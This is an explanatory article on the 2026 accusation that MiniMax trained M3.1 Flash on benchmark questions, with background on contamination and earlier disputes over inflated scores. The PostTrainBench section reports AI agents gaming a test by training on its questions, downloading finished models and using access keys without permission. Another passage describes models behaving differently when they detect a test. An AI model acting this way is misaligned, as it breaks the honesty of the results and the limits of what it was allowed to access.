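# The benchmaxxing accusation against MiniMax M3.1 Flash

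## What benchmaxxing is, and who is involved

In October 2026, testers in China accused the Chinese AI company MiniMax of training its language model M3.1 Flash on the questions that outsiders use to test such models. MiniMax had released the model on 19 October with scores far above those of its predecessor, M3. Within days, the testers reported that it did well on old questions and badly on new or altered ones. The accusation is unproven. In the fullest account of the affair, the guest column *MiniMax的低价攻势，撞上“背题”疑云* ("MiniMax's low-price offensive runs into suspicions of memorised answers") (DoNews, 2026), Shuzhi Benliu points out that no request logs or training records support the accusation.

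The alleged practice, known by the slang word benchmaxxing, is training or tuning a model to score high on particular benchmarks without a matching gain in general ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare AI models. Other developers had faced similar accusations since April 2025, and people now use the word for anything from bad luck to fraud.

### How a benchmark score comes about

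The scores at issue come mostly from Artificial Analysis, a private firm that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Its Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one number. Version 4 was in use when M3.1 Flash came out, and Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 on 27 October.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets out the procedure for version 5. The firm's software sends the model each question with a standard instruction and no worked examples. A grader then marks the reply. For some benchmarks the grader is a program that runs tests on the model's work; for others it is a second language model that compares the reply with a reference answer. On most of the benchmarks an attempt $i$ earns $p_i = 1$ if it is right and $p_i = 0$ if it is wrong, and the score is the average over all $k$ attempts, repeats included:

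$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

The index is a weighted average of nine such results. HLE-Diamond, for example, has 1,000 difficult reasoning and knowledge questions and counts for 10% of the index. A model that gets 50 more of them right gains five points on that benchmark and half a point on the index.

Small differences in how a test is set up can change a model's score by more than the gap between two competitors, so Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. Micah Hill-Smith, one of its two founders, said in an interview with the podcast Latent Space, *Artificial Analysis* (2026), that Google once put 32 worked examples per topic into its prompts to get a score for Gemini 1.0 Ultra that beat GPT-4's. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers still publish coding scores with very little information about the prompts, tools and settings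 they used.

A benchmark measures ability indirectly, through a sample of questions. A model that gets 60% of them right should get about 60% of similar questions right when a customer asks them. Results on one benchmark also help predict results on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assigned each model a single number for overall capability and checked how well that number predicted its scores. The average R² was 0.71 (1 would be perfect prediction) on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Among the exceptions, Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images.

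A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 studies, lists a lack of construct validity among the recurring problems with benchmarks, alongside contaminated data and the gaming of results.

Memorised questions break the sampling argument in a simple way. Suppose a model would get a share $a$ of fresh questions right, but has memorised a share $c$ of the test and always gets those right. Its expected score is

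$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

With $a$ at 40% and $c$ at 25%, the model scores 55%. A better model that has memorised nothing, with $a$ at 55%, gets the same score. Because the score alone can't distinguish the two models, the testers who suspected MiniMax looked for questions that could not have been in its model's training data.

### What people mean by the word

Definitions of benchmaxxing differ on whether it requires wrongdoing. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, defines it as feeding a model old test questions that are available online. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026), a study of speech recognition, defines it by its effect, as reported gains that come from a benchmark's peculiarities rather than from general improvement. Many of the top models in that study reproduced the benchmark's written transcript even where the audio contradicted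 it. This is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether anyone planned it.

It helps to separate four things, and an invented benchmark will do for all of them: a public geography quiz with 500 questions.

**Accidental contamination.** Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a teacher posts forty of the quiz questions, with answers, on a forum. A developer's software collects that page along with billions of others, and the model then answers those forty questions correctly from memory. Few people would call this cheating, but the score is still wrong. People usually argue about how hard the developer should have looked for test questions in the training data.

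**Deliberate training on test questions.** An engineer downloads the quiz, has a stronger model write a full answer to each of the 500 questions, and adds the questions and answers to the training data, perhaps reworded so that a text search won't find them. This is generally considered cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, calls training on the test set the "cardinal sin" of evaluation in machine learning.

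**Heavy practice on tasks of the same type** is the disputed case. The developer trains the model on 100,000 newly commissioned geography questions in the style of the quiz, but not on the quiz itself. The model's score rises from 60% to 85%, while its ability to plan a delivery route does not change. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that he would not really call this "shenanigans". He said that once everyone watches a benchmark, developers work on whatever it measures, and scores can rise faster than general ability. He gave the example of competition mathematics, where models have become exceptional but the skill carries over only partly to work such as coding.

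*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) offers experimental support for both sides of that dispute. When the researchers chose training data to match a group of common benchmarks, the resulting models did best on those benchmarks but fell behind other models on tasks outside the group. Matching the data to a wide range of benchmarks produced broadly capable models. Whether training toward benchmarks builds general ability therefore depends a lot on how narrow the set of benchmarks is, which outsiders rarely get to see.

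**Recognising a test in order to treat it specially.** The company's servers look for the quiz's standard opening sentence and pass any request containing it to a larger, more expensive model. People generally regard this as cheating too, because ordinary customers never get the model that earned the score. A model can also pick up signs of a test and behave differently without anyone planning it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It is less clear that anyone is to blame in that case. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which deals with safety tests, warns that evaluation awareness could make a model's behaviour under test an invalid guide to its behaviour in real use.

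The suspicions are that MiniMax deliberately trained the model on test questions and gave tests special treatment. DoNews reported that users of the Chinese forum Linux.do discussed whether the model had memorised questions, and that some guessed MiniMax was also detecting tests as they came in. Accidental contamination could produce many of the same symptoms, and very narrow practice could produce some.

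### How test questions reach a developer

Public questions leak into training data because developers gather enormous amounts of text and code from the web, where test makers also post their questions so that others can check the results. For example, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, is a 2.1-megabyte file on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Its 500 tasks come from twelve open-source projects, with 231 from the web framework Django alone. The original repairs are in those projects' public histories, so a developer who excluded the file could still collect the answers along with the code.

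The simplest way for developers to filter their training data is to search for exact strings from the test, but this misses a lot. It misses paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* notes in its review of earlier work, and datasets derived from a benchmark without copying its sentences. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a more careful check, which compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The check looked for exact matches, then near-duplicates, and also assessed similarity of meaning. It requires access to the training data, so only MiniMax can run one like it on its own models.

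The obvious remedy is to use tests whose makers keep the questions or answers private. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave such tests more weight "to prevent gaming", and they make up 60% of the total in version 5 of the index.

Even private test questions can reach a model's developer. Most testing goes through an API, the online interface through which outsiders send questions to a model running on a company's computers. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it receives the questions. Artificial Analysis tested M3 through an API after the model's release in June, and Binkg, a blogger who is one of MiniMax's accusers, suspects that MiniMax picked out those requests and trained its next model on them. Shuzhi Benliu accepts that a company running its own API would have the technical opportunity to do this, but that is not evidence that MiniMax did.

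To use this opportunity, a company would have to store the requests, pick out the test questions from its ordinary traffic, work out the answers (the tester sends only questions) and train on the result. Artificial Analysis makes the questions harder to pick out by repeating its tests from accounts registered without its own domain name, which it calls a mystery shopper policy. Hill-Smith described this as a defence against a developer that serves testers a different model from the one the public gets. It probably does less against harvesting, because the company still receives the question text. Artificial Analysis also publishes its prompt templates, so a search for the standard wording might find the requests whichever account sent them. For factual questions, a reference work or a stronger model could supply most of the answers. None of these steps looks difficult for a company that builds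 language models, and all the direct evidence would be inside the company.

A developer can learn from a hidden test even without seeing the questions. If it is allowed to submit many versions of a model and see each score, it can keep the version that happens to score best.

Once a model's weights (its trained parameters) are published, testers can run it on their own machines, so the developer can't collect their questions through its API. MiniMax published the weights of M3.1 Flash on 23 October, but Artificial Analysis had already scored the model on launch day, four days earlier.

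### What MiniMax stands to gain from a ranking

Benchmark results have influenced funding for AI research for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped dry up funding, and how a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 helped revive the field.

MiniMax started in late 2021 and released its first text model in April 2022, some months before ChatGPT. It also makes speech, video and music models. Its language models form the M series, and M3 was released on 1 June 2026. An earlier model in the series, M2.5, scored 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified in the chart that Willison reproduced, one point behind the leader, Claude 4.5 Opus.

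The company listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026. In *MiniMax靠什么实现AGI？* ("What will get MiniMax to AGI?"), the business writer Fan Dongcheng (范东成, 2026) reports that its shares rose from an issue price of HK$165 to a peak of HK$1,330 in March, then fell to HK$186 in late July. They fell 15.7% on the day M3 came out. That fall can't be attributed to rankings alone, because MiniMax raised its prices the same day without warning, but Fan also reports that the model fell short of users' expectations. The shares recovered somewhat after MiniMax released a better-received video model at the end of July.

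MiniMax's main source of revenue has changed too. In 2025 about two-thirds of its $79 million in revenue came from consumer apps. In the first half of 2026 revenue reached $116 million, and 63% of it came from API access and other services for developers and businesses. The adjusted loss for those six months was $293 million. Fan thinks MiniMax competes mainly on price and not on the quality of its models; in September M3 ranked seventeenth on the Intelligence Index. A cheap model that scored close to the leaders would be much easier to sell. That gives MiniMax a motive for benchmaxxing, but any company that sells API access has much the same motive.

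### What Artificial Analysis sells

Hill-Smith and his co-founder, George Cameron, began Artificial Analysis as a side project in 2023, when Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and found nobody who compared models independently. They launched the website in January 2024, and two years later had just over 20 staff. Pearl stresses that the firm is neither a standards body nor an academic institution, but developers still quote it. Google cited its first place on the Intelligence Index in the second sentence of its announcement of Gemini 4 Carbon, and Artificial Analysis' *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists MiniMax among the organisations that have publicly cited the firm.

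Artificial Analysis's rankings are free to read. The firm earns its money from custom testing and from subscriptions, which cost small organisations $417 a month per seat. Some of its customers are the companies it ranks. It offers model developers private benchmarking and launch support, which Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised as a package of performance metrics, brand assets and "independent validation". Under its stated rule, providers cannot pay for results, changes of method or a place on the site. Hill-Smith says that no developer has objected to the undercover accounts, because each wants to be sure that its competitors can't manipulate the results either.

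All of this depends on readers believing the scores, so a model that ranked high by memorising answers would hurt the firm as well as the model's buyers. The main defence against memorisation is new questions, which are hard to write. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) thinks developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to build meaningful benchmarks at the frontier.

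## How earlier accusations were tested, April 2025 to September 2026

Meta, OpenAI and several smaller developers faced disputes about inflated scores before MiniMax did. These varied widely in how much anyone could check, so they give some idea of what it would take to prove or disprove the accusation against M3.1 Flash.

### Llama 4 and the version nobody could use

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025. Its announcement highlighted Maverick's score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. The score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers then noticed in the small print of Meta's documentation that the company had given LMArena an "experimental chat version" rather than the model it had released. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*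 (2025) notes that this didn't explicitly break LMArena's rules.

This accusation was easy to check, because Meta had disclosed the substitution and LMArena had the votes. LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they showed the experimental version writing longer replies with more formatting and many emoticons. When LMArena corrected for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. LMArena also tested the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Score differences between models were often marginal, so the gap of thirty places probably makes the difference look larger than it was.

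In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) on 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to please human voters, and announced new rules. Meta replied that it experiments with "all types of custom variants".

A more serious accusation came from an anonymous post reproduced in Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. The writer, who claimed to have resigned over the matter, alleged that Meta's leadership had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into post-training, the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta, answered that this was "simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the model's uneven quality to services that had not yet set it up properly.

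In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". He was talking about swapping models, not training on test questions, though people sometimes cite his remarks as proof that Meta cheated in every way alleged. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had also said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. The anonymous writer's allegation remains unconfirmed.

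### Private testing on LMArena

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a broader complaint about LMArena. It analysed data on two million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, and found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions of a model at once, with no obligation to publish the results. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4, or 43 counting LMArena's separate ranking for models that handle images. Google had tested ten, the start-up Reka one, and academic laboratories none.

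To see why this matters, it helps to know how LMArena turns votes into scores. It assigns each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$, chosen so that the model's chance of beating model $j$ in a vote is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The site then converts strengths to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes. A model's measured score $\hat\beta$ is partly luck, since it depends on which users happened to vote. A developer that tests $N$ versions and publishes only the best one therefore gets a flattering number on average, even if all the versions are equally good:

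$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

Nobody disputes the inequality, only its size. *The Leaderboard Illusion* is inconsistent on this, giving a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Both figures come from simulations. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much variation the researchers chose to put in. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. A lead of 11 points means winning about 52% of votes.

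Singh and colleagues also tested this on LMArena itself, submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is noise. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only its best result. If the reported margins of about 21 points are ordinary 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score about 21 points too high on average. This is well short of 100 points, but it's enough to move a model up several places in a crowded ranking, at least until new votes dilute the advantage.

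The researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Part of that gap may be a real difference in quality, and LMArena thinks it is good to help developers find their best version. The site first responded that it only publishes the score of the model a developer releases. Willison was unimpressed and pointed out that this misses the main issue, which is that a company can submit dozens of models and quietly drop the scores it doesn't like.

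The paper's findings on access to data are closer to what MiniMax's accusers suspect. A developer that serves its model through its own API receives every question LMArena users put to that model. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data involving it. By the paper's estimate, OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models had together received 29.7%. These questions help predict later ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

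To estimate how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with seven billion parameters on different mixtures. They compared the copies with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from LMArena users, and ran MMLU, a general knowledge test, as a control.

| Share of LMArena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
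| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. LMArena objected that the result doesn't carry over to its real ranking, because ArenaHard is judged by a language model instead of human voters. The objection has some merit, though Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the ranking. Either way, the experiment is good evidence that training on questions collected from a test's own traffic can raise the score on that test alone. It doesn't show that any company did this. The researchers think developers probably use the data, but they didn't have any developer's training records.

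Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on LMArena, and they began the study because they thought Cohere's models were getting too few votes. LMArena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, that any developer may submit unreleased models for testing, and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It did not dispute the count of 27 for Meta. It also promised that if a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, it will label the published score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in after release.

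### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 tasks that it had itself put together in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

One problem was that many of the tasks were broken. In each task, a model has to repair a fault in a real piece of software, and hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way. One task, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features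 that were not in the description.

About 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model with no prior knowledge would score at most around 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, and OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible.

This pointed to the other reason, contamination. In one of those tasks, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only`. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that the web framework Django had introduced an option of that name around version 4.1. A programmer who knew Django well might have remembered the same detail, so this example suggests contamination but doesn't prove it.

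OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a separate model checked that GPT-5 was not giving the answers away. The results were much harder to explain innocently:

- GPT-5.2 reproduced a repair from a short snippet of the task description.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
- Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to produce details of both the description and the repair, down to the line numbers.

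This is strong evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks in training. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so it's unclear how many points each model gained. A recited repair also doesn't show intent, because the repairs are public. Anthropic led the ranking at the time, which gave OpenAI a motive to discredit it, but the evidence was just as damaging to OpenAI's own model.

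OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The same questioning found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete repair. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### GLM-5.2 and the records of its runs

In July 2026, critics claimed that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been overfitted to a benchmark called PostTrainBench. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of a test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure.

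The charge is a little confusing, because raising benchmark scores is the task in PostTrainBench. The model under test works as an agent. It is given a small language model that has not been trained for conversation, and has ten hours on one high-end processor to train it to score as high as possible on a target benchmark. When *PostTrainBench* (2026) came out in March, the best agent reached 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same small models that their developers had trained for users.

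Some agents had cheated by training the small model on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they found to generate data without permission. A high score on PostTrainBench could therefore reflect at least two kinds of benchmaxxing. The agent may have cheated during its ten hours, or its developer may have prepared it for this test beforehand.

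In the comparison reproduced on AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2* page, GLM-5.2 scored 34.3%, up from 20.1% for GLM-5.1, which appears to be its predecessor. The best model listed scored 37.2%. GLM-5.2 improved by even more on other long programming tests, from 18% to 46.2% on DeepSWE and from 30.5% to 74.4% on FrontierSWE, so the 14-point gain looks less suspicious than it would in isolation. We can't tell from the scores whether the model had become much better at this sort of work in general or Z.ai had overfitted it to several tests at once.

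Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the researchers behind PostTrainBench, used the published records of GLM-5.2's runs to defend it. Such records are far better evidence than a score, because an agent that trains on the test questions has to obtain them and write code that uses them, and both steps should be visible in a full log. Andriushchenko knows better than most people what cheating on this test looks like, though he has some stake in the benchmark's reputation.

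The records cover only the ten hours of the run, though, so they can't show what Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on beforehand. A developer could openly give its model practice at this type of task. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), published in November, does this with a large supply of artificial tasks modelled on the same problem, to build the skill into the model itself. This counts as overfitting if the skill doesn't carry over to other training jobs.

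An agent training a model can evidently do very well on one target and badly on another, which gives some reason to worry in general. *TrainExplorer* (2026) lists results for several agents that trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got it to 93.5% on a test of using software tools, above the official version's 84%, but to only 13.6% on ArenaHard, where the official version scored 49.2%.

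### Soofi S and the mislabelled questions

The training data settled the accusation against Soofi S, a model released in July 2026 by a consortium of German research institutes and companies. Soon after the release, outsiders found lightly rephrased questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, in that data. Elie Bakouch, a machine-learning researcher, was among those who drew attention to the problem.

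They could find it because the consortium had been unusually open. Soofi-Team's *Soofi S Pretraining Report v1.0* accounts for every source in the roughly 27 trillion tokens of training text (a token is about a word or part of one). The team says outsiders can reconstruct about 99% of the mixture.

The developer admitted the error in a revised report, summarised in a 24 July update to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The team had deliberately included rephrased practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks to teach the model what tests look like. It meant to take only the questions that each benchmark sets aside for training, but GPQA has no such set on Hugging Face, and all its test questions carry the default label "train". The team's software selected questions by that label, so it collected all of them, in English and in machine-translated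 German. A full audit found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, none of which the team had used to evaluate the model.

During training, the model's score on the affected questions had risen from 32.3 to 43.4. Nobody at the consortium noticed anything odd, because the rise was smooth and no larger than on other tests. The final score was also low for a model trained on the questions in two languages, so it had not learned all the answers. A modest, steady gain therefore doesn't prove that a model's training data is free of test questions.

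The consortium removed GPQA from its evaluation, recalculated the results of all 16 models, and reports that their ranking did not change. Ellamind, a company in the consortium, also ran a test on questions it had kept back, which broadly confirmed the results. But The Decoder had reported at launch that Soofi S beat a comparable Nvidia model by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond, and that figure is no longer valid.

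The explanation is believable, since anyone can check how Hugging Face labels GPQA. It suggests that accidents like this are common. Most developers don't publish their training data, so a similar mistake by another developer would probably go unnoticed.

### Muse Spark 1.3 and the borrowed scores

Llama 4 continued to affect how people read Meta's numbers. When the company introduced the first Muse Spark model in April 2026, Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, brought up the earlier episode and made his judgement conditional on independent tests. Muse Spark 1.3 followed in September, in the same week as new models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the four companies announced these scores:

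| Model | Developer | Announced score |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Marie argues that the numbers, which appear to show that Meta had overtaken everyone, don't support that conclusion because they do not come from one controlled experiment. He objects to how the companies ran and presented their tests, but offers no evidence that Meta trained on the questions.

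On a test like DeepSWE, a model works inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools, limits how long it runs and handles its errors. A better harness can raise the score without changing the model. Marie cites the researchers who built a harness called SWE-agent and used it to improve the results of an older model, GPT-4 Turbo, by 10.7 percentage points. The whole spread between Meta and Anthropic on DeepSWE was eight points. The effect may well be smaller for current models, but even a somewhat smaller effect could change the ranking.

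Marie also traced where the companies got their rivals' scores. Google stated that it had copied a result for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's table repeated a run of four figures from Anthropic's and added one from Google's. Meta disclosed that its comparisons mixed its own tests with official rankings and other companies' claims. Marie thinks reusing a score is acceptable if the source is clear and the conditions match. She considers it unfair for a company to tune the set-up for its own new model and then compare its score with old results for everyone else.

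The tables gave different scores even for the same model on the same test. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and Meta reported 68.3%. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3%. Meta's score for its rival's model was nearly twice Anthropic's own, so bias against competitors is unlikely to explain the differences. Different versions of the test, or different tools and time limits, are a more likely explanation, as Marie also thinks.

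His argument is a good reason to distrust the DeepSWE ranking, but it doesn't show what the right ranking is. To find that out, one tester would have to run all four models in the same harness with the same limits, or give each developer an equal chance to tune its own harness.

### Evidence that settled something

Most of the decisive evidence in these disputes could come only from the developer or the tester. Meta disclosed in small print which version it had submitted, and LMArena's test of the released version showed how much difference that made. The training data of Soofi S proved contamination but also made an innocent cause plausible. GLM-5.2's run records could be used to check a charge of cheating during the test, but not one about earlier training. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception, because outsiders can ask a model to recite the test's questions without knowing how the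 model was trained. Reciting a question is strong evidence that the model saw it in training, but a model that fails to recite it may still have learned from it.

Other evidence justified a closer look but was not enough to establish cheating. Early users' poor impressions of Llama 4 were consistent with either cheating or faulty installation. The anonymous post made specific claims but included no documents. GLM-5.2's sudden improvement could have come from a better model, and different test conditions could have explained the conflicting tables in September.

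Intent was harder to establish than contamination. Meta said it had deliberately tuned a version of Maverick for LMArena's voters, but nobody in these disputes proved that a developer had knowingly trained on test questions, the main charge against MiniMax.

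## From M3 to the launch of M3.1 Flash, June to 19 October 2026

M3, the predecessor of M3.1 Flash, has 428 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It uses only about 23 billion of them to process each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. MiniMax-M3*. This makes it much cheaper to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters for every token.

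M3's main new feature was its method of handling long inputs. A standard language model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation. M3 first roughly selects blocks of earlier text and then compares the token only with those blocks, a technique called sparse attention. MiniMax said in its June announcement that, for a million-token input, M3 used one-twentieth as much computation per token as the previous model. M3 also accepted images and video.

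On 8 June, M3 scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, five points more than the previous model, M2.7. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026) reports gains on most individual tests, including a rise from 87% to 93% on the science test GPQA Diamond, and a small loss on one coding test. The score put M3 one point ahead of the best models with open weights, but by August, as Willison noted, Artificial Analysis ranked a DeepSeek model with 304 billion parameters above it.

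The 55 can't be compared with M3.1 Flash's October scores, because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder by then. M3 itself scored 44 on one later version of the index and 29 on another. The 29, from a later edition of Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* page, is the right baseline for the launch of M3.1 Flash.

### The Space Bunny trial

In late September, a free, anonymous model called Space Bunny appeared on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Developers liked it. Some guessed that OpenAI had made it, and others guessed Google.

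Users traced Space Bunny to MiniMax through its tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Developers generally build their own tokenizers, so one company's model may cut a phrase into three tokens where another's cuts it into five. Customers pay by the token, so an API normally reports how many each request contained. If two models report the same counts for many odd strings of text, that suggests they share a tokenizer. Users tested one set of 24 strings and another of 50, and Space Bunny's counts matched those of MiniMax's M series, according to 字母榜's *MiniMax M3.1实测* (2026) ("MiniMax M3.1 tested").

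A match like that is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it only identifies the tokenizer, because anyone who trains M3's published weights further will probably keep it. Genspark, for example, had already turned M3 into a model for making slides. A second clue came when MiniMax released M3.1 Flash Preview under its own name, with closely matching specifications. On 2 October ifanr's *和 Opus 5.5 同题交卷，MiniMax M3.1 让 Flash 开始超纲了* (2026) ("Given the same tasks as Opus 5.5, MiniMax M3.1 takes Flash beyond the syllabus") still treated the connection as unconfirmed. MiniMax confirmed it at the launch on 19 October.

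MiniMax says Space Bunny processed more than 200 trillion tokens while it was anonymous. It reportedly processed 56.7 trillion in ten days on OpenRouter alone, though MiniMax's launch post doesn't give that figure or break down the total. Both numbers are very large by earlier standards. Hunter Alpha, another anonymous model, passed one trillion tokens within days of appearing in March, according to AlgeriaTech. *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026) reports that MiniMax's own M2.5 led OpenRouter in February with 2.45 trillion tokens in a week. If the OpenRouter figure for Space Bunny is right, it averaged about 40 trillion a week, or 16 times as much as M2.5.

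This doesn't mean that 16 times as many people used it. Space Bunny was free, and coding agents use enormous numbers of tokens because they usually resend the whole history of a job to the model at every step.

The trial also gave MiniMax a lot of other people's test questions. Dax, a co-founder of the coding tool OpenCode, encouraged users to try Space Bunny on the tasks they had used to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. MiniMax could in principle have stored these requests and trained on them before the launch, but nobody has shown that it did, and it would have had only about three weeks to do so.

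Early reviews of the preview were very favourable. ifanr gave it prompts that people had published alongside Opus 5.5's results, including one for a 15-second video portfolio, and preferred the preview's version for a technology project. 字母榜 found the two models about equal on most design tasks. Both reviewers judged a handful of results by taste, so their reviews are weak evidence of how the models compare. But the preview produced working animations and games from these prompts, which is hard to explain by memorised answers.

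### MiniMax's own results

MiniMax launched the finished model on the evening of 19 October. It published the six results below and appears to have run all the tests itself. The tests measure how well a model works as an agent, carrying out a job over many steps with software tools.

| Test | What the model has to do | M3.1 Flash | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Add features to software, repair faults and test the result | 73.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017: 77.0%; Claude Opus 5: 74.0% |
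| OSWorld V2 | Operate a computer across several applications | 61.7 | First among Chinese models |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex tasks from professional work | 29.6% | First among Chinese models |
| BankerToolBench | Do banking work that involves several documents and tools | 76.2 | Claude Opus 5: 76.2 |
| CyberGym | Reproduce real security flaws in software | 82% | In the same range as GLM-5.3 |
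| AutomationBench v1.0.6 | Complete business tasks across several online services | 62.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017: 60.5; Claude Opus 5: 50.3 |

The scores for DeepSeek's model come from 智东西's *正面硬刚DeepSeek！MiniMax M3.1 Flash发布，输出卷到200+TPS，价格砍到1/2* (2026) ("Taking on DeepSeek head-on"), which worked from MiniMax's charts. DeepSeek had released V4.1 Flash-1017 on 17 October, two days before M3.1 Flash launched. It was the obvious rival because it was also a cheap Chinese model for the same kind of work. M3.1 Flash trailed it by 3.3 points on DeepSWE and led it by 1.7 on AutomationBench. M3.1 Flash also scored 23.0 on a test of code repair, more than twice DeepSeek's score, and 43.4 on HLE, a test of difficult academic questions, slightly above DeepSeek's.

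M3.1 Flash therefore led on most of the tests with a comparison, but MiniMax chose the tests. A company that can pick from dozens of benchmarks will usually find some where its model does well. Caijing's *MiniMax M3.1 Flash上线，性能全面加强，速度提升3倍，价格降低70%* (2026) ("MiniMax M3.1 Flash goes live") concludes that DeepSeek's model is better at software engineering and that MiniMax's is better at business workflows and security. That sounds reasonable, though the article carries a notice that it is company publicity.

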